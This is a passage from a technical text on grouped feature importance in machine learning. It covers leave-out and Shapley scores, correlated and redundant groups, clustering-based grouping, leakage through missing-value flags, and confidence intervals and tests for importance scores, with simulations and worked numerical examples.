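Correlated groups can also predict more together than the sum of what each predicts alone, even if the best predictor simply adds their contributions. For example, blood creatinine rises with both kidney damage and muscle mass. Suppose damage and muscle mass are independent, each with a variance of 1, and the creatinine reading is their sum. If the outcome is kidney damage, the reading alone explains 0.5 of its variance, and muscle mass alone explains none. Together they explain all of it, because subtracting muscle mass from the reading leaves the damage. The gap is 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5. Statisticians call a feature such as muscle mass a *suppressor*, because it removes irrelevant variation from another feature.

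Ontivero-Ortega, Faes and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition*, simulated two hidden signals, each of which had two recorded features. In both pairs, one feature had a correlation of 0.5 with the signal and the other a correlation of 0.3. Alone, they explain 0.25 and 0.09 of its variance. The pairs differed only in the correlation between the features:

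| Correlation between the features | Explained together | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| −0.5 | 0.65 | −0.31 |

The positively correlated features are partly redundant. The negatively correlated features act as suppressors for each other, and their LOGO scores of 0.56 and 0.40 are far above their LOGI scores.

With many features, one feature may be redundant with some and complementary to others. Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues therefore propose looking for the sets of other features that make its leave-out score as low and as high as possible. They define

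unique part = lowest score

redundant part = score alone − lowest score

synergistic part = highest score − score alone

Checking every set takes too long when there are many features, so they add features to the set one at a time and stop when the change could be due to chance. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) uses the same three parts and leaves the lowest score negative when adding the feature makes predictions worse.

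Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues applied their method to simulated detector data on 4.75 million protons and lighter particles called pions. Momentum made only a small unique contribution to distinguishing the two. It was redundant with the scattering angle and the response of an inner detector, but synergistic with velocity, probably because momentum and velocity together determine a particle's mass. In data on 6,497 wines, density and residual sugar were the most synergistic features for predicting quality. The model was a linear regression without products of features, so this synergy must have come from correlation.

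### When redundancy and interaction cancel

A gap of zero doesn't prove that two groups are independent and don't interact. König and colleagues give an example with two normally distributed features of variance 1. In one version, the features are independent and Y = X₁ + X₂. In the other, their correlation is 0.5 and

Y = X₁ + X₂ + √6 X₁X₂

In both versions, each feature alone explains exactly half of the outcome's variance, and the two together explain all of it. LOGO, LOGI and Shapley scores therefore all agree with each other and are the same in both versions. Even training models on every possible subset of the features and comparing their losses couldn't distinguish the two versions.

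König and colleagues solve this by training one more model, which can use any interactions within each group but none between the groups. Let v(additive) be the amount by which the best model of this kind reduces the loss. The gap, with its sign reversed, then splits into two terms:

interaction = v(1 and 2) − v(additive)

dependence = v(additive) − v(1) − v(2)

In the second version, the outcome's variance is 10.5, each feature alone explains 5.25, and the best additive model explains 7.8. The interaction term is 10.5 − 7.8 = 2.7, and the dependence term is 7.8 − (5.25 + 5.25) = −2.7, so they cancel. For the creatinine example, interaction would be 0 and dependence 0.5, which identifies the benefit as suppression.

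The method also helps explain LOCO scores for real features. When König and colleagues predicted house prices, longitude and latitude were of limited use alone but highly predictive when combined with the other features, since together they give the exact location. Proximity to the ocean was useful alone, but the model could do without it because the coordinates contained the same information.

### A simulation with two near-copies

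Au and colleagues simulated three groups, two of them almost identical, using the same formula as in the first example, Y = 2U + V plus a little noise. They made each of the ten features in the first group by copying U and adding random errors to a tenth of the cases. They made the second group by copying the first and adding tiny errors. They made the third group the same way as the first, but from V instead of U.

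The table compares their results with the exact scores for perfect copies. The exact Shapley values assume a linear model that divides its weight equally between the copies. The three numbers in each set are for the first copy, the second copy and the independent group, in that order.

| Score | Exact | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| LOGO | 0, 0, 1 | −0.01, 0.00, 1.01 |
| LOGI | 4, 4, 1 | 3.93, 3.93, 0.58 |
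| Shapley value based on permutation | 4, 4, 2 | 4.12, 4.01, 1.54 |

The Shapley values are about twice the 2, 2 and 1 in the first table because they are based on shuffling. This doubling affects all three groups, so it doesn't change their order. The overlap between the copies therefore explains why the independent group is the only one that matters by LOGO but the least important of the three by Shapley value.

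Au and colleagues' sequential procedure, which repeatedly adds the most useful remaining group, revealed the overlap. It chose the first copy first in 46 of 100 random subsamples and the second copy first in the other 54. The independent group always came next and lowered the average squared error from 1.2 to 0.2. The remaining copy passed the very low threshold for inclusion in only 15 subsamples. These results show that the model needs only one of the copies.

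### Credit for a proxy

Shapley values can also give credit to a variable that doesn't appear in the true function at all. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen return to the product Y = ZW plus noise and add a third feature Q, a proxy for Z. For example, Z might be an expensive test and Q a cheap one that measures the same thing less accurately. All three features have a variance of 1, and the correlation between Q and Z is ρ. For ρ = 0.9, the scores are:

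| Score | Z | W | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOGI | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LOGO | 0.19 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value for loss | 0.23 | 0.635 | 0.135 |

Q adds explained variance in only one of the six possible orders. When W joins first and Q second, Q substitutes for the missing Z and explains ρ² = 0.81 of the variance. Q's Shapley value is therefore 0.81/6 = 0.135. Without Q, Z and W would each have a Shapley value of 0.5. Adding Q lowers Z's value by 0.27, of which half goes to Q and half to W.

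Yasenov and Adams-Cohen don't consider the credit for Q an error, because Q carries information that would be useful if Z were unavailable. But the hospital would be wrong to conclude that it should buy the cheap test in addition to the expensive one, and the LOGO score of 0 is correct for that decision.

As with model B's postcodes, conditional SHAP can give Q credit even if the trained model ignores it. Interventional SHAP would give Q zero credit, as would ablation.

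### Can a score ignore correlation?

Both Shapley values and LOGO scores change when features become correlated, even if the formula that produces the outcome stays the same. Verdinelli and Wasserman illustrate this with four cases. The outcome is β times a feature W, plus γ times each of the other features, plus noise. Every feature has a variance of 1. In the table, all scores are for W, and d is the number of features, including W.

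| Case | LOGO | Decorrelated LOCO | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Independent features, W used | β² | β² | β² |
| 2. Exact copies, only W used | 0 | β² | β²/d |
| 3. Independent features, W not used | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Exact copies, all but W used | 0 | 0 | γ²(d − 1)²/d |

Verdinelli and Wasserman's table lists the last Shapley value as γ²d². The value here differs because theirs is too high, as the earlier example with ten copies showed.

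Decorrelated LOCO is the only score in the table that depends on the formula alone. In *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021; journal version 2024), Verdinelli and Wasserman define it as the leave-out score that a feature or group would have if it were independent of everything else. The calculation for the laboratory results would have four steps:

1. Train the full model.
2. Combine each patient's other features with the laboratory results of every patient in turn, and record the predictions.
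3. Average these predictions for each patient, which gives the prediction without laboratory results.
4. Average the squared differences between the predictions in step 2 and the averages in step 3.

For a linear model and a single feature, the result is the squared coefficient times the feature's variance, no matter how strongly the feature is correlated with the others.

However, cases 2 and 4 can describe the same data. With ten copies, a coefficient of 9 on W alone produces the same outcomes as a coefficient of 1 on each of the other nine, so no amount of data could show which description is right. The Shapley value of W is 8.1 under both, but its decorrelated score is 81 under the first and 0 under the second. Verdinelli and Wasserman therefore conclude that the importance of W can't be estimated when the features are perfectly correlated.

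When the correlation is strong but imperfect, the decorrelated score is well defined but hard to estimate, because step 2 creates combinations of features that rarely or never occur and the score then depends on extrapolation. Verdinelli and Wasserman, who call correcting for correlation "a Faustian bargain" in their later paper, compare the resulting uncertainty to that of a regression coefficient. Correlation widens the coefficient's confidence interval without changing the coefficient itself. With two features, the interval is about 2.3 times as wide at a correlation of 0.9 as it is for independent features, and about 7 times as wide at 0.99.

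They suggest two ways to make estimation easier. One is to leave out any other feature whose correlation with the group exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5, and calculate an ordinary leave-out score. In the first example, this would remove group 2 before scoring group 1, so each copy would score 4. The other is to assume that the group has a linear effect while the other features can have effects of any shape. The fitted line then gives predictions for combinations missing from the data. This narrows the intervals, but the score can be wrong if the true effect is curved.

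Whether a score should ignore correlation is also debatable, and *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) argues that the answer depends on what the user wants importance to mean. In *Disentangled Feature Importance*, Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) similarly distinguish selecting features from explaining where predictive information is found. They consider LOCO well suited to selection, where a feature that duplicates another should score zero. For explanation, they propose transforming the features into independent ones, scoring those, and assigning the scores back to the original features according to how strongly each varies with the independent ones.

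In the first example, Du and colleagues' method gives each copy the full 4. The three scores then add up to 9, although the groups together explain only 5. Du and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't mean a feature is indispensable, since several features may get credit for the same information.

### What joint removal can settle

For a practical decision, it is often simpler to remove the overlapping groups together. Three leave-out scores are enough to measure how far two groups can replace each other when all the remaining groups are present:

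overlap = LOGO(1 and 2) − LOGO(1) − LOGO(2)

For the two copies of U, the overlap is 4 − 0 − 0 = 4. For Z and W, it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. In the hospital example, removing laboratory results and notes together raises the loss by 0.16, and their separate scores are 0.07 and 0.05, so the overlap is 0.04. This equals the part shared by only these two groups in the seven-part table.

Removing groups jointly can thus distinguish redundant groups from useless ones. If groups 1 and 2 were both noise, their separate scores would still be 0, but so would their joint score. The joint score also doesn't depend on how a model divides its weight between copies. Shuffling both copies together raised the loss by 8 in all three linear models, although their separate scores ranged from 0 to 50.

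Testing every pair is feasible with a moderate number of groups. Ten groups have 45 pairs, so an analyst would train 56 models for each fold: the full model, 10 that each omit one group, and 45 that each omit a pair. Exact Shapley values require far more. But tests of pairs can miss wider overlap. If a third laboratory also recorded U, removing any two of the three would cause no loss, and the loss of 4 would appear only when all three were removed. Strong correlations among several groups are a reason to test larger sets.

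The overlap is still a net figure, so it may be zero because redundancy and interaction cancel, as in the example from König and colleagues. A joint score also does not show which copy a deployed model relies on. An auditor would have to shuffle the copies separately or use interventional SHAP to find out.

Joint removal also can't divide the 4 between the two laboratories. The hospital would need a sharing rule, such as the Shapley value, to do that. If the hospital only wants to know whether it can cancel both contracts, it can use the joint score directly.

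## How does the choice of groups change the result?

To score two laboratories jointly, an analyst treats their columns as one group. Grouping the same columns by type of test or by how strongly they are correlated would give different scores.

Gregorutti and colleagues used several groupings in a study of aircraft landings. They predicted landing distance on 1,868 flights from 23 measurements, such as altitude and airspeed, recorded over the 512 seconds before touchdown. They converted each measurement's curve into coefficients that describe its shape at different times and levels of detail. Grouping the coefficients by measurement showed that measurements related to the aircraft's path, such as elevator position, were among the most useful. Grouping the altitude coefficients by time identified two important periods: 460 to 400 seconds before touchdown, when the aircraft levels off, and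 the last 60 seconds. These results help an airline decide which measurements to monitor and when.

### Groups from knowledge and groups from clustering

Groups based on domain knowledge combine features that share a source, a sensor or a cost. They are useful for making decisions because they match what someone can buy, drop or forbid. For example, if one payment covers a whole blood panel, its results belong in one group even if they are barely correlated.

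Au and colleagues show that shuffling the columns of one categorical variable separately, rather than together, can hide how much the variable matters. They simulated two variables with four categories each and the same effect on the outcome. The first entered a linear model as a single feature and the second as three yes-or-no columns. Shuffling the first variable gave a score of 2.63, and shuffling the three columns together gave 2.65. Shuffling the columns one at a time gave scores of 2.45, 1.00 and 1.71.

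Clustering algorithms form groups from the data, usually by putting strongly correlated features together. This suits exploratory questions, such as which parts of the brain carry information about a disease. Chamma, Thirion and Engemann (2023) note in *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping* that grouping restores some of the statistical power that conditional scores lose when features are strongly correlated. However, a cluster may not correspond to anything in practice. For example, a cluster of haemoglobin, age and three words from the notes isn't a single test or service that a hospital could cancel.

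Some methods combine the two approaches. *Auditing automated research assessment* (2026) starts with features that theory suggests are correlated, groups them into separate blocks, and shuffles each block as a unit. It discards a block only if the whole block shows no predictive signal. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) mentions a third source of groups, the structure of the model, such as the patches an image model divides a picture into.

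Groups of correlated features can also help to score single features. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) scores a feature after removing all the other features correlated with it, much like the earlier method with a correlation threshold.

### Equal influence but different correlation

Even when groups are independent of one another, correlation inside them can affect their ranking. Au and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases with four groups of ten features. Each of the first three groups contributed to the outcome through the same formula,

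Z = 3X₃² − 4X₅ − 6X₇ + 5dX₉

where the subscripts number the features within the group, and d is 1 or 0 depending on X₈. The outcome was the sum of the three contributions plus noise, and the fourth group had no effect.

Each group consisted of ten copies of a hidden signal, with a proportion of the cases altered in each copy. In one version, this proportion was 10 per cent in every group, which gave correlations of about 0.9 within groups, and all the methods scored the first three groups equally. The other version kept 10 per cent in the first and fourth groups but used 30 per cent in the second and 60 per cent in the third.

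In this second version, the scores fell as the correlation within the group weakened. With a random forest, the third group's permutation-based scores were on average less than half of the first group's. The scores fell less with a support vector machine, and retraining was less sensitive to the correlation than permutation, but no method gave the three groups equal scores.

Au and colleagues looked for an explanation in each tree's first split, which has the most influence on the tree's predictions. The trees split first on every feature in the first group more often than on any feature in the other groups. This was true even of first-group features that weren't in the formula. The trees rarely split first on the influential features of the third group. This is presumably because any feature in a tightly correlated group can stand in for the whole group, while a feature in a loosely correlated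 group carries only its own part of the signal. The forest therefore learned less of the third group's effect, and this is reflected in its importance scores.

But part of the fall is probably real, because groups with the same formula can differ in population importance. For features with variance 1, −4X₅ − 6X₇ has a variance of 52 if the two features are independent and 100 if they are identical. The X₉ term has the opposite sign and offsets some of this increase. Under this design, the third group's contribution has roughly a fifth less variance than the first group's, too small a difference to explain the forest's result.

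When features are much more correlated within some groups than within others, an analyst can repeat the analysis with another kind of model. If a loosely correlated group then ranks higher, the first model probably failed to learn that group's full effect.

### Dividing by the number of features

Large groups often score higher simply because they contain more useful features. Gregorutti and colleagues therefore divide a group's permutation score by its number of features when they compare groups of different sizes. They argue that choosing the smaller of two groups with almost the same score gives a more compact model. They also note that if the features are independent and contribute additively, the divided score equals the average of their individual scores. They call the divisor a heuristic choice and leave open which divisor is best.

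Au and colleagues show that the division can reverse a ranking. They simulated eight independent features, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the outcome

Y = 2X₁ + 2X₃ + 2X₇ + noise

The first group contained X₁ to X₆, and the second contained X₇ and X₈. The scores are Shapley values based on shuffling, averaged over 500 simulations with a random forest.

| Group | Features | Useful features | Score | Score per feature |
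|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.18 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.27 |

The first group carries twice as much information but ranks second when scores are divided by the number of features, because four of its features are useless. Au and colleagues suggest calculating Shapley values for the individual features instead. The analyst can then see that only two features in the first group matter, drop the other four, and keep a smaller group with all the information.

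Adding useless features to a group doesn't necessarily change its undivided score. In a simulation by Gregorutti and colleagues, a group with only one informative feature kept the same score as it grew from 2 to 16 features. Its score per feature would have fallen to an eighth of its original value.

A per-feature score is useful when each feature adds a similar burden, as when every question lengthens a survey. It also suits methods designed to find a compact set of features, such as *GRASP*. It is misleading when the number of features in a group is arbitrary. If software represents the same clinical notes with 300 numbers instead of 100, their score per feature falls by two-thirds, although the information may be the same. When deciding what to buy, the hospital should compare each group's undivided score with its price.

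### Growing a group one feature at a time

Verdinelli and Wasserman propose a way to study a single feature whose importance may be hidden by correlation. The analyst builds a group around it:

1. Start with a group that contains only the feature of interest, and calculate its leave-out score.
2. Find the remaining feature most strongly correlated with the group, and add it.
3. Calculate the score of the enlarged group.
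4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the group contains every feature, and plot the score against the size of the group.

For step 2 they use canonical correlation, the highest correlation that any weighted sum of the group's features has with the candidate.

One demonstration of the procedure uses ten features, three of which (W, Z₁ and Z₂) have correlations of 0.95 with each other. The outcome is 2W²Z₁² plus noise, so Z₂ has no effect of its own. With the best possible predictors, the score for W alone is about 16, which is fairly low only because Z₁ and Z₂ can largely replace W. Adding Z₁ to the group raises the score to 60, and adding Z₂ as well raises it to 343. The remaining seven features are irrelevant, so adding them doesn't change the score.

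The order can affect the shape of the curve. Z₁ and Z₂ are equally correlated with W, so which one joins first is random. If Z₂ joins first, the second score is 21 instead of 60, but the third is still 343.

Apart from estimation error, the curve never falls, and adding a useful feature raises it even if that feature is independent. As with pairs of groups, a rise indicates overlap when it is larger than the added feature's own leave-out score. Verdinelli and Wasserman also plot their score divided by the unpredictable variance, but that version can fall as the group grows, which makes it harder to read.

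### Testing every branch of a clustering tree

Clustering usually forces the analyst to choose how many groups to form. Paillard, Collas and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Variable Importance with Statistical Control for Medical Data-Based Prediction*, avoid this choice by testing groups of every size in a tree. Their method, hierarchical conditional permutation importance, has five steps:

1. Start with each feature as its own cluster, and repeatedly merge the two clusters whose merger adds least to the variance within clusters (Ward's method). The mergers form a tree with single features at the bottom and one group of all features at the top.
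2. Hold out one fold of the data and train the model on the rest.
3. For each group in the tree, replace its values in the held-out fold with conditional draws, and record the rise in loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every fold, and use a t-test across the folds to get a p-value for each group.
5. Raise each group's p-value to the highest p-value among the larger groups that contain it.

After step 5, a feature can be significant only if every larger group that contains it is significant too. For example, a feature with a p-value of 0.01 inside a cluster with a p-value of 0.03 ends up with 0.03. The analyst can follow the significant groups down the tree to see how precisely the predictive information can be located. The number of groups, and therefore the computation, grows in proportion to the number of features. A tree for 116 features contains only 231 groups.

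The method also limits the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of at least one false discovery. Paillard and colleagues prove that multiplying the p-values by the number of features keeps this rate below the chosen level for any set of non-overlapping groups in the tree, if the models are estimated well enough. The guarantee applies to groups, so a significant group may still contain useless features. In simulations with 400 cases and 124 features, the method controlled the error rate even with very strong correlations, and it found the important features at least as well as testing them individually did.

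Paillard and colleagues applied the method to brain scans from 1,616 people: 760 healthy controls, 529 with mild cognitive impairment and 327 with Alzheimer's disease. The features were grey matter densities in 116 brain regions. The model distinguished Alzheimer's disease from mild impairment with an AUC of 0.78, and for this task the method identified the hippocampi and other regions already linked to the disease. The left and right caudate nuclei were significant as a pair but not individually, because their densities had a correlation of 0.84. SAGE identified all the same individual regions as well as others, some of which were probably only correlated with the important ones.

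A second application tested whether recordings of brain activity show if a person's eyes are open or closed. The data came from 1,234 healthy people and contained 442 features, one for each combination of 26 electrodes and 17 frequency bands, all with correlations above 0.9. The basic method found nothing significant. Paillard and colleagues then added a rule that makes the scores of two branches add up to the score of the group they form, so importance no longer vanishes lower in the tree. This version selected 55 features, mostly around 10 hertz and at the back of the head, where closing the eyes is known to increase activity.

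A model with only these 55 features kept 96 per cent of the full model's performance. This is weak evidence for the selection, because the features are so strongly correlated that many other sets of 55 might do as well. The selection's match with known biology is more convincing. Paillard and colleagues have not proved that the added rule controls false discoveries, and they warn that the clustering can introduce randomness.

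### Features that belong to two groups

Groups can overlap. A patient's age, for example, may appear in both the demographic records and the clinical notes. If the hospital wants to stop using age altogether, the analyst should remove it from both. But if the hospital wants to stop using only the demographic records, age should stay in the notes. The model would still have access to it there, so removing it would overstate the loss.

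Overlap can also make groups indistinguishable. In the earlier simulation by Zhao and Williamson with 14 groups, the three informative groups shared predictive features, and removing a group meant removing all its features. Any model in their ensemble that included one of the three also used features from the other two, so the same models remained for calculating all three scores. The ensemble detected the three groups in every repetition but could not rank them by importance.

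Backward elimination, which repeatedly deletes the lowest-scoring group, works poorly when groups overlap. Gregorutti and colleagues did not use it for groups based on time because most coefficients belonged to several of these groups. One coefficient, which described the overall level of the curve, belonged to all of them, so deleting any group would have removed a useful feature from the rest.

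### Information that remains after removal

A group's score is too low if removing the group leaves some of its information in other columns, but that information would also be lost if the group were unavailable in practice. Flags for missing values often cause this. As *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) explains, whether a patient has a laboratory result often depends on clinical decisions, so a missing result can be informative. If the analyst deletes the results but keeps columns that record which tests are missing, those columns can still give the reduced model information about which patients doctors were worried about.

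In the hospital example, removing the laboratory results raises the loss by 0.07. Suppose the removed group also includes the flags that record which tests doctors ordered, and that removing the results alone raises the loss by only 0.04. The 0.04 measures what the results add when the model already has the flags. The 0.07 is a better guide to the effect of cancelling the tests, because the hospital would then have no orders to record.

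*The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) shows that there is no neutral way to separate ordering decisions from test results, so the difference of 0.03 is not simply the contribution of the ordering decisions. If a column contains −1 for every patient without a test, it already records that nobody ordered the test, so deleting a separate flag changes nothing and the flag's LOGO score is zero. Restricting the analysis to tested patients removes the ordering decision instead of measuring it. If the analyst fills in values for the untested patients, the result generally depends on how the analyst chose those values.

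Text can cause a similar problem. If doctors quote laboratory results in their notes, a model trained without the laboratory columns can still use the quoted figures. After the hospital stops testing, new notes won't contain these figures, so the loss will be larger than the LOGO score. The analyst can get a better estimate of the loss by deleting the quoted figures before training the reduced model.

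Features may also contain information about the outcome that won't be available when the model is used. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) grouped features by when they become available. Removing two features that arise only after a diagnosis lowered the AUC of all ten models by about 0.05, from 0.89 to 0.84. Much of the models' apparent success at screening therefore came from people who already had a diagnosis. Clustering may not find such a group, because correlations don't show when a feature becomes available.

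### What to report about the groups

Readers can interpret a group's score only if they know what the analyst removed. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science based on machine learning, includes checks for two relevant errors: letting test data influence the preparation of the training data, and using features that are proxies for the outcome. A report on group importance should cover these and state:

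- which features each group contains, why they belong together, and whether the analyst chose the groups before seeing any scores;
- for clusters, the algorithm, the measure of similarity, the rule for choosing the number of clusters, and whether the clustering used only training data;
- how strong the correlations are within and between groups;
- what happened to shared features, missing-value flags and columns calculated from the group;
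- whether the scores are divided by group size, with the undivided scores alongside.

If another grouping is equally reasonable, the report should give its results too. In the landing study, Gregorutti and colleagues merged closely related measurements, such as the positions of the left and right elevators, and the ranking stayed the same.

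## How large must a drop be before it counts?

Even a well-chosen group can get a positive score by chance. If removing the notes raises the hospital model's loss by 0.02, the notes may contain useful information, or the held-out data may happen to include a few patients for whom the reduced model did badly. To judge the score, an analyst has to know how much it would vary across repeats of the whole analysis.

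### Why repeated runs differ

Scores from retraining vary for four reasons:

- **Test cases:** Another sample of held-out patients would give both models different average losses.
- **Training sample:** Models trained on other patients would make different predictions.
- **Random seed:** Neural networks start from random weights and see the training cases in random order. Random forests pick cases and features at random.
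- **Tuning:** A hyperparameter search may settle on different values each time, especially if several settings perform almost equally well.

Two runs of the same configuration can differ even on identical data because of the seed and the tuning. An analyst can measure this variation by training the full model several times and comparing the losses. If two full models typically differ by 0.02, a single score of 0.02 for the notes is no evidence that they help. For learning algorithms that use randomness, *xplainfi* recommends refitting several times and averaging the scores.

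### Comparing the models patient by patient

The full and reduced models predict the same held-out patients, so the analyst can subtract their losses for each patient and then study the differences. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the average, is

standard error = (standard deviation of the differences) / √(number of test cases)

Suppose the differences across 2,000 test cases have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The standard error is 0.6/√2,000, or about 0.013. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean, from about −0.006 to 0.046. It includes zero, so these test cases don't show that removing the notes made the predictions worse. If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, the analyst would need about 3,500 cases for the interval to exclude zero.

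Pairing makes the interval much narrower because it cancels noise shared by the two models, as using the same folds does. Suppose each model's losses have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the two sets of losses have a correlation of 0.92. The paired differences then have a standard deviation of 0.6, as above. If the analyst instead tested each model on a separate set of 2,000 patients, the standard error of the difference in mean loss would be 0.047, three and a half times as large.

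This interval is for two particular fitted models and reflects only the choice of test cases, not variation from the training sample, the seed or the tuning. Suppose the true difference between the models varies with a standard deviation of 0.02 when both are retrained with new seeds. The combined standard error is then √(0.013² + 0.02²), or about 0.024, and the interval widens to about −0.027 to 0.067. Averaging over ten seeds would reduce the standard error to about 0.015, but that still wouldn't include variation from the training data.

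Repeated random splits into training and test data capture more of the variation. However, the training sets overlap, so the resulting scores are not independent, and dividing their standard deviation by the square root of the number of splits gives too small a standard error. *xplainfi* offers a correction by Nadeau and Bengio, which replaces the usual variance of the average with

(1/J + test cases / training cases) × variance of the J scores

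With 25 splits that each use 90 per cent of the data for training, the bracket is 0.04 + 0.11 = 0.15 instead of 0.04, so the corrected interval is almost twice as wide. According to *xplainfi*, the corrected interval has better coverage than the uncorrected one, but its coverage is still imperfect.

### Cross-fitting

Williamson and colleagues construct intervals for population importance, which compares the best possible predictors. Their procedure, *cross-fitting*, adds a variance calculation to the usual retraining on folds:

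1. Calculate a score for each of K held-out folds, as in ordinary ablation by retraining.
2. In each fold, calculate how much each held-out case pulls the score up or down. For an average loss, this is the case's loss difference minus the fold's average difference. Average the squares of these values to get a variance.
3. Average the K scores and the K variances.
4. Calculate the interval as the average score ± 1.96 × √(average variance / total number of cases).

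The interval still accounts only for the variation between cases. Williamson and colleagues prove that this is enough in large samples. The best predictor minimizes the loss, so a small difference from its predictions raises the loss only in proportion to the square of that difference. If the models are good enough, the effect of the training sample is negligible compared with the width of the interval.

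A fitted model is "good enough" if the typical distance between its predictions and the best predictions shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of cases. With 16 times as much data, this distance must fall by more than half. The bias depends on the square of the distance, which then falls by more than a factor of four, while the width of the interval falls by exactly four. The bias therefore eventually becomes small relative to the interval's width. Both models must meet this condition, and the population importance must be above zero. Accuracy also requires that few cases have probabilities very close to one half, where a tiny error changes the predicted class. Cross-fitting removes a separate restriction on how complex the learning algorithm can be.

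The required rate is hard to reach when there are many features. Verdinelli and Wasserman require the best predictor's smoothness, roughly the number of times it can be differentiated, to exceed half the number of features. With 40 features, that means more than 20 derivatives. The rate is easier to reach if the predictor has a simpler structure, such as a sum of single-feature effects. If the models learn too slowly, the interval may be centred in the wrong place. Verdinelli and Wasserman call it a *variability interval* in that case, because it covers the procedure's average result instead of the true importance.

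They found that random forests can have this problem even when the true relationship is linear. In a simulation with 21 features, the estimated importance fell further below its true value as the correlation between features increased. Their remedy is to fit a linear regression first and train the forest on its residuals.

In the simulations by Williamson and colleagues, the coverage of all the cross-fitted intervals approached 95 per cent as the sample grew towards 4,000 cases. Adding many irrelevant features lowered the coverage in small samples.

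Verdinelli and Wasserman also describe the *HulC*, an interval that doesn't need a standard error. For 95 per cent coverage, the analyst divides the data into six blocks, calculates a separate score in each, and takes the range from the lowest to the highest. If each score is equally likely to fall above or below the true value, the chance that all six fall on the same side is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3 per cent. Since every block has its own training run, the range also reflects variation from the training sample, the seed and any tuning, but each model learns from less than a sixth of the data. Ensembles of models trained on small random subsets, or minipatches, provide another kind of interval.

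### Why ordinary intervals fail at zero

The most common question about a group is whether it contributes anything, but the standard theory fails when it contributes nothing. If a group has no population importance, the best predictors with and without it are identical. As the fitted models improve, their predictions converge, and both the differences between their losses and the standard error shrink towards zero. The remaining score comes from estimation errors in the two models, and the interval becomes too narrow to allow for them.

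Suppose a linear regression includes a group of 100 noise features that are independent of everything else. The noise in the outcome has a variance of 1, and the analyst trains on 10,000 cases and tests on another 10,000. The noise features raise the full model's loss by about 100/10,000 = 0.01, so the group's expected score is −0.01. The differences in loss across test cases have a standard deviation of about 0.2, which gives a standard error of 0.002. A typical 95 per cent interval runs from −0.014 to −0.006 and excludes the correct value, zero.

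More data doesn't make the bias small relative to the standard error. With a million training cases and a million test cases, a group with zero population importance has an expected score of −0.0001 and a standard error of 0.00002, so the expected score is still five standard errors below zero. For a group with a population importance of 0.5, the standard error at this sample size would be about 0.0016, so a bias of 0.0001 wouldn't matter.

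In this example the bias is negative, so the analyst would not conclude that the noise is useful. But if the reduced model has the larger excess error, the bias is positive and a useless group can appear highly significant.

### Three remedies

All three remedies make the interval or test less precise, so that the bias no longer dominates.

Williamson and colleagues measure the full model's performance on one half of the cases and the reduced model's on the other. The two results then vary independently, so their difference has a substantial standard error even when the true importance is zero. This method produced the p-values for the HIV feature groups described earlier. In simulations with a useless feature, it kept the false-positive rate at the intended level only when combined with cross-fitting. However, the two models are no longer compared on the same cases, and Reyero Lobo and colleagues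 report that this loss of pairing substantially reduces the power to detect real importance.

*Significance Tests of Feature Relevance for a Black-Box Learner* (Dai, Shen and Pan, 2021) keeps the pairing but adds an independent random number to each test case's loss difference. In the example with 100 noise features, adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 raises the standard error from 0.002 to about 0.01. The bias is then one standard error instead of five, and with a million cases it is a tenth of a standard error. The test set must also be small enough compared with the training set, because extra test cases shrink the standard error without reducing the bias.

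The result of such a test depends on the random noise and on the split into training and test data. Dai and colleagues therefore repeat the split, usually three to ten times, and combine the p-values. One of their rules multiplies the q-th smallest of U p-values by U/q, where the analyst has to choose q in advance. If five splits give p-values of 0.006, 0.009, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.20, the rule with q = 3 gives 0.012 × 5/3 = 0.02.

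Verdinelli and Wasserman widen the interval by s/√n at each end, where s is the standard deviation of the outcome. This adds no randomness, so another analyst with the same models gets the same interval. They report that the results are not sensitive to the exact amount. However, scores based on squared error are in squared units and s is not, so the size of the extension relative to the score depends on the units chosen. Measuring length of stay in hours instead of days multiplies the score by 576 but the extension by 24.

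The table shows each remedy applied to the earlier example, which has 2,000 cases and a mean difference of 0.02. The assumed standard deviations are 0.6 for the added noise and 1.2 for the outcome.

| Method | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paired interval | 0.013 | −0.006 to 0.046 |
| Separate halves | 0.067 | −0.11 to 0.15 |
| Added noise | 0.019 | −0.017 to 0.057 |
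| Wider interval | 0.013 | −0.033 to 0.073 |

The interval from separate halves is five times as wide as the ordinary one. The other two are narrower here, but their widths depend on constants the analyst chooses. Verdinelli and Wasserman call all three approaches, including their own, ad hoc. They know of no interval that is reliable for every true value and also becomes as narrow as possible when that value is zero.

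Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose a different test, *semi-knockoffs*, which works on single features and needs no separate test set. They make two altered copies of the data. In the first, they replace the feature with values predicted from the other features plus a shuffled residual. In the second, they do the same but also use the outcome to make the prediction. If the feature adds no information about the outcome, the model should have similar losses on both copies. A rank test compares the losses. Its p-values are valid in samples of any size if the two prediction rules are known exactly, but in practice the analyst has to estimate them.

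### Testing two fitted models

The difficulty at zero arises because the target compares ideal predictors. LOCO, from Lei and colleagues' *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, compares two fitted models instead. For each new case, the analyst subtracts the full model's absolute error from the reduced model's. A Wilcoxon test then ranks these differences by magnitude and checks whether the positive differences outweigh the negative.

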